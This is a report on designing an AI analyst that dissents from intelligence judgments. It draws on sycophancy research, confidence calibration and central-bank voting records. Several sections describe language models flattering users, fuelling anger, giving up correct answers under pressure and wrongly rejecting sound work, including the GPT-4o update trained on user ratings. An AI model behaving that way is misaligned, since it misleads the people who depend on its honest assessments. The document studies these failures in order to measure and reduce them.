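Designers of interruption software have mostly let users choose the settings. LookOut's users could set its thresholds, and *Coordinates* describes another Microsoft system that let people put a dollar value on being interrupted at different times. Letting users choose makes sense for email, particularly since research cited in *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) found that people differ a good deal in how much they mind interruptions. An email user who sets the value too high mostly hurts themselves, but if an official does so, soldiers or embassy staff may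 be harmed.

An official who rejected every dissent would also soon stop receiving any if the system followed the rule in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022). The software it describes offers advice only if the person has at least a 50% chance of accepting it. The designers wanted to spare people the effort of reconciling their own view with contrary advice.

This affects the rule for dissent less, because high stakes can make up for a low *r*. The embassy dissent is worth sending as long as its chance of correcting an error is above about 13%. Below that, the system should look for a different reader before giving up, because *r* depends on who receives the dissent. Another official, or a congressional committee entitled to see the judgment, might be more willing to act.

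An agency can make manipulation harder by fixing *c* for a year at a time and applying the same figure to every subject. It can write a formula in advance for any increase needed during a crisis. An inspector general could also use the log to identify which disagreements would have become formal dissents under last year's figure.

It would also help if the agency promised to send readers the five disagreements with the highest expected net benefit each year, even if none met the current threshold. Officials would lose about ten hours in a year when the analysts did well, but they would still see the five most important objections if somebody had set *c* to suppress dissent.

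## Language models: how often they disagree, and whether their confidence can set a threshold

The rule for dissent depends on *q*, the probability that the agreed judgment is wrong, and an AI analyst would probably get it from a language model. A model's rate of disagreement doesn't measure *q*, because developers can change that rate a lot through training and instructions even when the evidence stays the same. Asking the model for a probability works better, but the answer usually needs correcting against past results. Models are also poor at applying a threshold they are given, so an agency should apply it in separate software.

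### How an update made GPT-4o too agreeable

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user against the evidence. The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

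OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, the few users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. An agency that trained an AI analyst on officials' ratings of its dissents would run the same risk, and officials might be happier with the system as it got worse.

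OpenAI already had a rule against this behaviour in its Model Spec, the published document on how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the document has "an entire section" on sycophancy. A developer's rules are therefore a poor guide to how often its model will disagree. A rule against sycophancy also doesn't specify which disagreements are important enough to put before a senior official.

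### How readily current models give way

Newer models still often give way to users. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had eight of them talk with a simulated user who repeated requests, cited personal experience or pushed back. Each conversation had five exchanges. Across 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy, the failure rate, as judged by another language model, ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The most common failure was dropping a well-supported position under pressure alone. About 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a test with only one exchange would have missed them.

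Ordinary users would probably see lower failure rates, since the researchers wrote each scenario twice and preferred versions that one of the eight models failed. The effect of instructions is more informative. When the researchers told the same models to put accuracy first in the same scenarios, Gemini's failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%.

Sycophancy can also produce disagreement. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models correct solutions to 200 engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up roofs and bridges. A simulated student insisted that the work was wrong, claimed that friends, a professor and the answer key all had a different result, and asked where the mistake was. On problems they had already solved themselves, Gemini 4 Argon rejected 1.6% of the correct solutions, Gemini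 3.1 Pro 25.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash 50%.

An official who dislikes an estimate could get an AI analyst to dissent by asking it what is wrong with the estimate. The dissent would look independent even though the official had prompted it. The agency should therefore log the question behind each dissent and send readers only the dissents that came from a standard, neutral question.

The truss study never asked a neutral question about correct work, so some models might have rejected it even without pressure. When asked neutrally about work with a planted error, the models identified the faulty step at least 90% of the time, but that is weak evidence of precision without the matching rate of false objections. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed only 78% of the correct solutions, so skill at solving the problems did not guarantee that a model would accept correct work.

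### Deference to the agreed judgment

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training to find where sycophancy begins. They inserted a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before some questions and measured how far the model's probabilities shifted. Even base models, which have only learned to predict text, shifted towards the claimed answer, and they shifted further when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source.

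A model that reads an agreed judgment, such as "the agencies judge that an attack is unlikely", may lower its own estimate of an attack just because the source is very authoritative. Part of that shift is sensible, because the agencies are usually right. *BASIL* (2025) points out more generally that a user's view can be valid evidence, so a changed answer may be rational. But an estimate already partly based on the agencies' view is a weak check on that view.

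The system could instead log one estimate from the evidence before it sees the agencies' judgment, and a second after it reads the drafters' reasoning. If the second is much closer to the agencies' judgment than the first, and the drafters offered no new facts or arguments, the likely cause is deference.

Language models also tend to drop an answer when the user objects, which Yao and colleagues traced to the training that follows pretraining. Base models mostly kept their answers after a plain objection, while every further-trained version dropped them more often. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained versions gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

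This would undermine the step in which an AI analyst sends a comment to the drafter before dissenting. A system that gives way regardless of its confidence would withdraw its best objections along with its worst. The study used small models and multiple-choice questions, so larger models may do better. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) also found that the balance between abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones depends on how much the model may write before it answers.

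### Models that object too much

Training against sycophancy can make a model reject sound claims, which researchers call over-correction. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested this on 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. A simulated user then suggested the correct answer, adding "I am not sure". Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. Models trained with the study's own method, which teaches them to reason about their uncertainty, accepted 64.8% to 79.6%. An AI analyst fine-tuned on examples of resisting users might keep dissenting after the drafters had shown that it was wrong.

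*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that methods for reducing baseless agreement often reduced justified changes of mind as well, apparently because both rely on some of the same parts of the network. Instructions can have a similar but milder side effect. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), telling models to resist the user's belief often reduced errors, by up to 6.5 percentage points in some settings, but it sometimes turned correct answers into uncertain ones.

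Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, also found that telling models not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and could backfire. It worked better to ask a model what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, which brought sycophancy close to zero in six models without making them ignore genuine evidence. An AI analyst could similarly estimate the chance of an attack twice, once as if the agencies had judged it likely and once as if they had judged it unlikely. If the two estimates were very different, that would mean the analyst's estimate depended mostly on the agencies' judgment.

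The choice of training examples also affects how often a model disagrees. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model that was trained on conversations in which it confirmed users' correct answers, and that then confirmed wrong answers too. For *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), researchers paired correct and incorrect user opinions so that their model would not learn to "always disagree". An agency that trained an AI analyst only on famous intelligence failures would teach it that judgments analysts agree on are usually wrong.

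Tests can have the same bias. *Euston* (2026) reports on a model trained to stop going along with false mathematical claims. The official test sets contained only false statements, so a model that called everything false could have done very well on them. *Euston* estimates that in a realistic collection where about 1% of statements were wrong, only about 1.5% of the model's "this is false" flags would be correct, hardly better than the 1% it would get by flagging every statement.

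A fair test of an AI analyst would therefore include many sound judgments, in roughly the proportion the agency produces, and record the stakes of each. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels every user claim for both validity and stakes, which would let a tester see whether a model objects only to errors that matter.

### Whether a model's confidence can serve as *q*

Researchers can ask a model how confident it is or read the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer. Stated confidence can be badly wrong on hard questions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, with a gap of 50 points.

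Probabilities taken from inside a model did much better on easier material. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-choice factual questions, and it got 63.7% right. They had already used another 1,000 questions to find a constant by which to divide the model's raw scores before turning them into probabilities. With this correction, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 5 points.

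The constant was 4.1, so the raw probabilities were far too extreme. With two options, the same correction would turn 98% confidence into about 72%.

If someone picked one of the model's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, the right one would have the higher confidence about 90% of the time. An AI analyst needs this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, as well as calibration.

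An agency could correct an AI analyst's probabilities in the same way if it had enough past judgments with known outcomes, though a correction that works for forecasts of harvests may not work for forecasts of war.

Both studies also measured a model's confidence in its own answers to questions that already had correct answers, whereas *q* is the chance that somebody else's judgment is materially wrong, often about something that hasn't happened yet. A model's confidence might be well calibrated when it recalls award winners but poorly calibrated when it assesses troop movements. Scored forecasts would be a much better test.

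Developers can also train models to state honest probabilities. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that subtracts the squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, it loses 0.24 on average by stating 60% and 0.33 by stating 90%. It therefore loses least by stating its true chance of being right, as long as it can estimate that chance accurately.

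### Confidence targets

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that guessing is always the best policy under this scoring. It proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target, *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

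If *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper's list of examples gives 2, which doesn't match its formula.) If a model's confidence is exactly 75%, its expected score for answering is 0.75 − 0.25 × 3, or zero, the same as for not answering. The expected score for answering is 0.2 points at 80% confidence and −0.2 at 70%.

An agency could adapt this to dissent by awarding one point for a correct dissent and nothing for silence, and keeping the same penalty for a false dissent. But it would have to lower the target as the stakes rise, because a single target of 75% would block the embassy dissent in the earlier example, which was worth sending even with a 15% chance of being right.

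The rule for dissent sets those targets. Suppose again that a dissent takes two hours to read and has a 50% chance of correcting an error, and that a false one does no harm beyond the time spent reading it.

| Stakes | Net gain from a correct dissent | Loss from a false dissent | Target (*t*) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.5 hours | 2 hours | 80% | 4 |
| 20 hours | 8 hours | 2 hours | 20% | 0.25 |
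| 100 hours | 48 hours | 2 hours | 4% | about 0.04 |

The penalty is the loss from a false dissent divided by the gain from a correct one. A target of 75% would suit judgments with stakes of a little over five hours but would be far too strict for serious ones.

A system that never dissented would score zero under this scheme, which may look good beside the score of one that dissented and was often wrong. The agency should therefore publish the hit rate next to the score. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule and cautions that it provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its true chance of success. Under that rule, a right answer at a threshold of 0.85 earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85.

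### Whether models obey a threshold

Wang and colleagues told their ten models how many points a wrong answer would lose, with penalties of up to 100. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least about 99% sure. The models almost never declined to answer, whatever the penalty, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding made hardly any difference.

The researchers then applied the right threshold to the models' stated confidence, instead of using the models' own decisions about whether to answer. This improved all ten models' results on Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3 Flash's average score under high penalties, adjusted for the size of the penalties, rose from −0.52 to −0.17. But all ten models still scored less than the zero they could have earned by answering nothing. Applying a threshold outside the model corrects for its failure to follow instructions,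 but not for its inflated confidence.

GPT-4o was more responsive in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, who told it to decline to answer whenever its confidence fell below a stated threshold. It declined more often as the threshold rose, but it did so too readily. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%. An AI analyst that did the same would fail to report many disagreements that readers had asked to see.

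Training can make a model follow thresholds more closely. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why earlier attempts failed. The usual method compares several responses to the same question and rescales the differences between their scores. After rescaling, a nine-point penalty for a mistake usually had the same effect as a one-point penalty, so training did little to teach the model to treat the thresholds differently.

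He and colleagues removed the rescaling and limited the largest penalties. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their small model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. This is real progress, but still well short of the 90% target. If dissents followed the same pattern, an agency that set the target to allow one false dissent in ten would get nearly two.

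For now, the model should supply only the probability, and ordinary software should correct it and compare it with the threshold. The agency could then change the threshold without retraining anything, and an inspector could check exactly why a disagreement stayed in the log. A model that raised *q* whenever a subject sounded important would count the stakes twice, because the threshold already reflects them. Encouragingly, the models' stated confidence hardly moved as the penalties grew in Wang and colleagues' test.

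### Language models as devil's advocates

An agency could also tell a model to argue against every draft. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a model helped groups choose between job applicants. As devil's advocate, it was instructed to identify the group's favourite, select a rival and give strong reasons for that rival in no more than 75 words. It was not asked to judge whether the group was wrong. An objection written this way may help people think, but like any assigned dissent, it can't be used to estimate *q*.

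Participants had mixed reactions in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), another study of a language model as devil's advocate. One junior group member felt less isolated, saying "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought it was better to save energy by deciding without the AI if the outcome would be the same. The researchers hypothesize that moderate challenge improves decisions, while too much overloads people and puts them off using the system. That fits what happened with reminders to doctors.

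The junior member's comment suggests that an AI analyst could encourage human dissent, contrary to the worry that it would give dissenters an excuse to keep quiet. It may do both. A nervous analyst could find it easier to support an objection the AI has already raised, while a senior official who wants to avoid a fight could leave the objecting to the AI.

### Why many dissents from one model may amount to one opinion

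Agreement between separate reviewers is valuable only if they make different mistakes. If two systems, each as accurate as the lenient one in the earlier example, reviewed the same 1,000 judgments and their errors were independent, they would both flag the same 32 of the 50 wrong judgments but only about 10 of the 950 right ones. A judgment that both flagged would have a 77% chance of being wrong, compared with 30% for one flagged by a single system working alone.

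Now suppose the second system is a copy of the first with slightly different instructions, and it repeats 90% of the first system's correct flags and 80% of its false ones. The two systems would then both flag the same 36 wrong judgments and 76 right ones, so a judgment flagged by both would have only a 32% chance of being wrong. The second opinion would add almost nothing, even if an official who received both found it convincing.

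Running one model many times shows whether its answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. Models from different developers should make more varied mistakes, though perhaps less varied than an agency would hope. Yao and colleagues tested base models from several developers, and all the models gave more weight to the professor. Models that different developers built from the same base may be even more alike, since later versions ranked sources in the same order as their base model.

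An agency could use its log to measure how often two systems wrongly flag the same judgment. If two lenient systems were independent, about 1% of correct judgments would be flagged by both. If the actual figure were 8%, readers should treat the systems' agreement as little more than one opinion.

The same problem arises within a single model's output. If a model wrongly believes that a president is about to lose control of the army, it might dissent from a dozen judgments about that country, and all twelve dissents would be wrong for the same reason. The number of dissents would not indicate how strong the evidence was.

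### When an update changes the rate

Successive models from one developer can respond very differently to the same material. In *PARROT* (2025), GPT-4 followed users' wrong claims more than half the time, while GPT-4.1 did so less than 15% of the time. In the truss study, Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 70.5% of the correct solutions under pressure, Gemini 3.8 Flash 89.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 98.5%. Their ability to solve the problems barely changed, from 92% to 95%.

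A much smaller shift would be enough to mislead an agency. The strict system sends about 35 dissents from 1,000 judgments, and 25 of those dissents are right. If an update raised the share of correct judgments that the system wrongly flags from 1% to 3% and changed nothing else, the system would send about 54 dissents, and precision would fall from 72% to 47%. An official who noticed only that dissents had risen by half might conclude that the analysts had become careless or the world more dangerous.

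The agency should therefore keep the model version and its instructions fixed until it has run the old and new versions on the same stored judgments. It would also need to recalculate the correction to the model's probabilities, because the old one may not suit the new version. Changes to the instructions need the same care, because they could alter an AI analyst's dissent rate overnight. During the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI changed the standing instructions within days, before it had finished restoring the old model.

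## Testing a dissent rate: central-bank votes and scored intelligence forecasts

Keeping a model's version and instructions fixed stops its dissent rate from drifting, but it doesn't show whether the rate was right to begin with. To find that out, an agency has to compare many of the system's disagreements with what later happened. Records from central bankers and Canadian intelligence analysts allow a similar comparison for people.

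### Votes that every member has to cast

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates at eight regular meetings a year. Its voting members must vote for or against each decision, so they cannot stay silent and hope a colleague will object, the way intelligence agencies stay silent and hope INR will.

Thornton and Wheelock (2014), in *Making sense of dissents*, recorded dissents on the Federal Open Market Committee from 1936 to 2013. Members rarely dissented in the first 20 years. Dissents rose sharply in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when inflation and unemployment were unusually high, but at other times the number of dissents did not track either one. The St. Louis Fed's *A Timeline of “No” Votes* counts 480 dissents up to 2016. The average per meeting ranged from zero under Chair Thomas McCabe to 1.42 under Chair William Miller.

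Compulsory voting doesn't reveal every disagreement. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared what members said at meetings between 1989 and 1997 with how they voted. By her corrected figures, voters disagreed aloud with the chairman's proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time, and with his proposed hint about future rates 19.1% of the time. The official votes covered both proposals, but only 7.5% of them were dissents.

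Meade suggests that members may have dissented only when the rate they wanted was far from the chairman's. If they wanted a slightly different rate, they said so and then voted with him. They may have feared that many dissents would weaken the institution, or felt that they should support the chairman because he had to defend the decision in Congress.

The threshold for dissent also seems to have depended on what other members did. *Is There a Limit on FOMC Dissents?* found that under Alan Greenspan, dissents depended partly on the alphabetical voting order and on how many colleagues had already dissented. This works like an unwritten quota, and the paper argues that it may have kept useful information from financial markets.

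Formal votes also leave out the views of people who have no vote. The Fed cut rates in December 2025 with three formal dissents, according to Morningstar's *Just how divided is the Fed?* Bloomberg's *‘Silent Dissents’ Reveal Growing Fed Resistance to Powell’s Cuts* (2025) reported that a much larger group of regional bank presidents who were not voting that year signalled that they opposed the cut.

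### Whether minority votes predict rate changes

Economists test whether these votes are informative by subtracting the rate a committee chose from the average rate its members voted for. In October 2026, ten members of the Fed's committee voted to hold rates and two voted to raise them by a quarter of a percentage point (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). The average vote was about 0.04 percentage points above the chosen rate. If minority votes are informative, rate rises should be more likely after a positive gap like this.

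*Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?* (Gerlach-Kristen, 2004) found that the gap helped predict the Bank of England's later decisions, even after accounting for financial markets' expectations. Those expectations also seemed to adjust to the published votes, so the dissents gave readers new information. *Predicting Bank of England's Asset Purchase Decisions with MPC Voting Records* (Neuenkirch, 2024) found a similar pattern for the bank's asset purchases.

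Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal (2010), in *Central Banks’ Voting Records and Future Policy*, extended the test to six countries and found that votes were informative in all of them. For five countries, the paper reports both how often votes split and how often the minority gave a correct signal about future rates:

| Country | Meetings with a split vote | Correct minority signals |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 70% | 67% |
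| Britain | 59% | 54% |
| Czech Republic | 46% | 71% |
| Poland | 46% | 64% |
| Sweden | 19% | 80% |

The figures for correct signals probably cover only meetings where at least a quarter of the board dissented, because the paper describes its calculation for those meetings. Individual votes were noisier. City AM's *One chart showing why it doesn’t really matter* reports a consultancy's view that speculation about whether a second Bank of England member would join a regular lone dissenter was almost meaningless.

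Even Britain's 54% may be a good result. The Bank of England left rates unchanged at 69% of its meetings. If a correct signal means that the Bank moved rates in the minority's direction at its next meeting, a random guess of "up" or "down" would have been right about 15% of the time.

Dissent can be frequent and still informative. Hungary's board split most often, but its dissenters did better than those in Britain and Poland. Sweden's rare dissents were the most reliable, as one would expect if its board members had a high threshold for dissenting. With only five countries, the link between frequency and precision could easily be chance.

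Frequent votes remain useful partly because they take almost no time to read. Everyone knows the question, the possible answers and how many people voted each way. A dissenting memo about an intelligence estimate needs far more attention. A column of the AI analyst's own probabilities beside the agencies' would work more like a vote.

Votes also have to be independent. Horváth and colleagues simulated committees of five in which each member had imperfect information about the best interest rate. When members relied on their own information, the chair's proposals won an average of 2.9 votes, and the gap between the average vote and the decision helped predict later rate changes. When members deferred to the chair, proposals won an average of 4.6 votes and the gap had no clear predictive value.

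In a volatile economy, or when members' information was poor, even independent votes lost much of their value. Enlarging the committee to seven restored some of that value because each new member brought new information, which extra copies of one AI model would not do.

A dissent is also less informative if readers could have predicted it. The St. Louis Fed's figures imply that regional bank presidents favoured tighter policy in 190 of their 227 classifiable dissents. Laura Ullrich, an economist formerly at the Richmond Fed, told Gioino that one of the October 2026 dissents surprised her but that she had expected the other, because the dissenter had explained her views at a conference two weeks earlier. An AI analyst that nearly always warned of more danger than the agencies did would be equally easy to discount, so its published record should show the direction of its dissents as well as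 their precision.

### Why a later rate change is an imperfect test

The Fed's recent dissents show how much a score depends on what the scorer counts as right.

| Meeting | Decision | What dissenters wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Hold | Two wanted a cut | Three cuts by December |
| October 2025 | Cut | One wanted a bigger cut, one wanted no cut | A cut in December, then a rise in September 2026 |
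| April 2026 | Hold | One wanted a cut, three objected to hinting at cuts | A rise in September |
| July 2026 | Hold | Three wanted a rise | A rise in September |

Jayakumar (2025), in *See How Often Fed Governors Have Broken Ranks*, quotes a New York Times report calling the July 2025 vote the first dual dissent in more than 30 years. A year later, three members dissented at Kevin Warsh's second meeting as chair. Burns (2026), in *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970*, says no Fed leader since the 1970s had faced such opposition so early. Rates later moved the way both groups of dissenters wanted, so the increase in dissent was more than random variation. Mint's *Fed holds rates, says more data will help next decision* confirms that rates rose in September.

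Two members dissented from the Fed's October 2025 rate cut, and which of them looks right depends on when their votes are scored. The member who wanted a bigger cut looked right in December, when the Fed cut again. The member who opposed cutting looks better after September 2026, although much had happened to the economy in between. An agency should set the date for scoring an AI analyst's dissent before anyone knows the outcome.

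A purely numerical test can miss objections to wording, as the Fed's April 2026 decision shows. According to Bloomberg's *Three Fed Officials Say Rising Uncertainty Drove Dissents* (2026), three dissenters did not dispute the rate but objected to signalling that the next move would probably be a cut. The gap between the average vote and the decision would have reflected only the fourth dissenter, who wanted a cut, and so would have wrongly pointed towards easier policy. Dissents that don't fit a numerical test are not unusual. The St. Louis Fed could not classify 59 of the 480 dissents in its data as favouring either tighter or easier policy. An AI analyst that objects to a misleading phrase should say what numerical belief the phrase would give readers, so that someone can score the objection.

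A hit rate should also be compared with chance, because a high one can be less impressive than it looks. Capital Economics counts 14 changes in the direction of the Bank of England's rate since 1997. Before 13 of them, at least one member voted for the change early and the majority followed within four meetings. But if 59% of meetings had a split vote, and each minority was equally likely to favour either direction at random, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one minority had favoured the right direction in the four meetings before a change. Luck would then account for ten or eleven of the 14 changes. This estimate is rough because members tend to repeat their dissents.

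The larger problem is that these studies compare dissents with the committee's later decisions. Those decisions may be wrong too, or may match a dissent because the minority persuaded its colleagues. A working paper summarised by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, finds that disagreement at the Fed comes mainly from different beliefs about economic trade-offs, and much less from different information or goals, so later data may not settle it.

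An intelligence agency could take the same shortcut by counting an AI analyst's dissent as right whenever the agencies later revised their judgment. Revisions are easy to count and often come years before the truth is known. But the AI would then score well by predicting what human analysts were about to think, and its dissent would be marked wrong whenever it caught an error they never noticed.

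### Scored intelligence forecasts

Intelligence forecasts allow a more direct test, because the scorer can compare a stated probability with what happened. The best-known example is Mandel and Barnes's 2014 study of Canadian strategic intelligence. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, a later study of Dutch military analysts, cites the Canadian study as evidence that analysts are relatively good at strategic forecasting. If so, wrong judgments may be rare, and even a good AI analyst may struggle to achieve high precision in its dissents.

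Mandel and Tetlock report in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that recent studies of strategic forecasts found analysts mostly underconfident, giving too little probability to things that happened and too much to things that didn't. Analysts' training nevertheless warns them mainly about overconfidence.

Underconfidence among human analysts could make an AI analyst dissent far too often. Suppose the human analysts give 100 events a 70% chance each, and 85 happen. A well-calibrated system might put each at 85%. It would agree that every event was likely, but if a 15-point gap justified dissent, it would dissent from all 100 forecasts because of the same underconfidence.

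In this example, the analysts' average squared error would be 0.150 and the system's about 0.128, where lower is better. The system would be more accurate, but not in a way that justifies 100 memos. The agency should first correct both sets of probabilities against past results and consider dissent only where a large gap remains. A single note could tell readers that events the analysts call "likely" happen about 85% of the time.

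Mandel and Tetlock also worry that blanket warnings against overconfidence just make analysts less sure of everything. Instructing an AI analyst to avoid false dissents could similarly make it dissent less without making it better at telling wrong judgments from right ones.

Regular feedback seems to help people more. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that weather forecasters are particularly well calibrated. It adds that the Good Judgment Project, whose forecasters excelled in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, credited its success partly to incentives that rewarded accuracy.

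### Replaying old judgments

The quickest way to test an AI analyst is to give it old judgments, with the evidence the drafters had at the time, and compare its dissents with what happened. An agency could run 1,000 judgments in a day and then try different thresholds for dissent without asking officials to read anything.

The test could mislead because the model's training data may include the outcomes. A model trained on histories of the Iraq war would probably dissent from the 2002 estimate whatever evidence it received. Removing names and dates might not help much, because the dispute over aluminium tubes and centrifuges is unusual enough to identify Iraq.

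The test is safer if the agency uses judgments settled after the model's training data ends and turns off any search tool that could find later reports. The agency could also ask the model about each outcome without giving it the file. If the model did much better than guessing from base rates would, it probably remembered some of the answers. A hit rate of 80% on older judgments and 50% on newer ones would also suggest this, although the newer judgments might be harder.

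This leaves a small test set that shrinks whenever a developer releases a model with more recent training data. The set also over-represents questions that resolve quickly. The surviving files may include too many famous failures, because officials have more reason to preserve and declassify those records than the records of routine successes.

### Silent running

An agency can avoid the memory problem by testing the system on live judgments, whose outcomes can't be in the training data because they haven't happened yet. In silent running, the agency records the system's dissents and scores them later without showing them to readers, so the dissents can't change anyone's behaviour.

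Horváth and colleagues had something close to this in their American and Polish data. The public could not see individual votes until after the next decision, and in the American records often not for years. The votes still helped predict rate changes, so public reaction can't be the whole explanation. Other committee members heard the arguments, however, and may have been persuaded by them. Silent running would rule that out too, as long as nobody leaked the dissents to the drafters.

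No agency could defend withholding a credible warning of an attack to protect an experiment. Before the trial starts, the agency should therefore set a level of stakes above which a named official sees the system's dissent immediately, and it should score those cases separately. This exception would remove the most important judgments from the cleanest part of the test, in which dissents stay hidden.

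Silent running also can't measure *r*, the chance that a dissent gets an error corrected, because it doesn't show how officials would respond. It can measure *q*, the chance that a judgment is wrong.

### How many dissents a test needs

Suppose an agency wants a system whose dissents are right at least half the time, and its true precision is only 30%. By luck, a poor system could still get five of its first nine dissents right. The usual standard for a test is a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists and an 80% chance, called power, of detecting a real one. The number of dissents required is roughly

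*n* = [(1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

where *p*₀ is the target precision and *p*₁ is the true one. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error risk and power. With *p*₀ at 0.5 and *p*₁ at 0.3, the top of the fraction is about 1.37. Dividing by 0.2 gives 6.83, and squaring that gives 46.6, so the agency needs 47 dissents with known outcomes.

| Test | Dissents needed | Time at 9 a year | Time at 35 a year |
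|---|---|---|---|
| 30% precision against a 50% target | 47 | 5.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 40% precision against a 50% target | 194 | 21.6 years | 5.5 years |
| One system at 30% against another at 50% | about 93 each | 10.3 years | 2.7 years |

The State Department's Dissent Channel averages nine dissents a year, and the strict AI system would send 35 if it reviewed 1,000 judgments a year. The estimates of how long it would take to collect enough dissents at these rates assume that every dissent resolves promptly and that the dissents are independent. If they came in groups of four about the same country, and outcomes within each group had a correlation of 0.5, the agency would need about 118 dissents instead of 47.

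Few agencies will keep one model for the five years it would take to judge it from its formal dissents, so they also need to score the logged disagreements that fell below the threshold. Suppose events settle 600 of a year's 1,000 judgments, and the system gave 100 of those 600 about a 15% chance of being wrong. About 15 of the 100 should turn out wrong. If 30 do, the difference is too large to blame on luck, and the system is underestimating the chance of error in that range. The agency would learn this within a year or so, even if none of the 100 had led to a formal dissent.

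The log can't entirely replace formal dissents, because a system may be accurate when it gives a 15% chance of error and overconfident when it gives 70%. The agency also has to score judgments where the system found nothing wrong, to learn how many errors the system missed. Even with 50 known errors, a measured hit rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

### Weighting the results by stakes

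Ordinary precision and hit rates count a misjudged harvest the same as a misjudged invasion. Suppose the agencies make ten errors, nine with a potential loss of one hour each and one with a potential loss of 100 hours. A system that catches only the nine small errors has a hit rate of 90% but prevents about 8% of the potential loss (9 of 109 hours). A system that catches only the large error has a hit rate of 10% but prevents 92% of the loss.

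The agency can weight precision similarly, by dividing the total stakes of the correct dissents by the total stakes of all dissents. But one large case can then determine the result, as it does here, so a good weighted score may be mostly luck. The agency should publish both the weighted and unweighted scores, along with the number of cases.

A fixed precision target is also inappropriate when the threshold for dissent depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, the embassy dissent was worth sending with only a 15% chance of being right. If the system sent 40 such dissents, getting about six right would be a success. Getting one or none right would suggest overconfidence, because a calibrated system would do that badly only about 1% of the time.

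### A trial with planted errors

To learn how readers respond to different dissent rates, an agency would have to vary the rate at random. It could recruit analysts and former officials to review 200 practice judgments over two months, with ten errors planted among them. The judgments should be in exercise papers that nobody could mistake for real intelligence.

One group would receive dissents at the strict system's rate, about seven for 200 judgments, with five of them right. The other group would receive them at the lenient system's rate, about 27 for 200 judgments, with eight of them right. Both groups would receive identical dissents on five of the planted errors, and the main measure would be how often readers corrected those five. Most of these errors should come in the second month, after readers have got used to how often the system objects.

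If readers corrected 80% of these errors in the strict group and 60% in the lenient group, the researchers would need about 82 independent results per group to detect the difference reliably. Each reader supplies five results, which are not fully independent. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same reader, the trial would need about 115 results, or 23 readers, per group, which is practical for a large agency.

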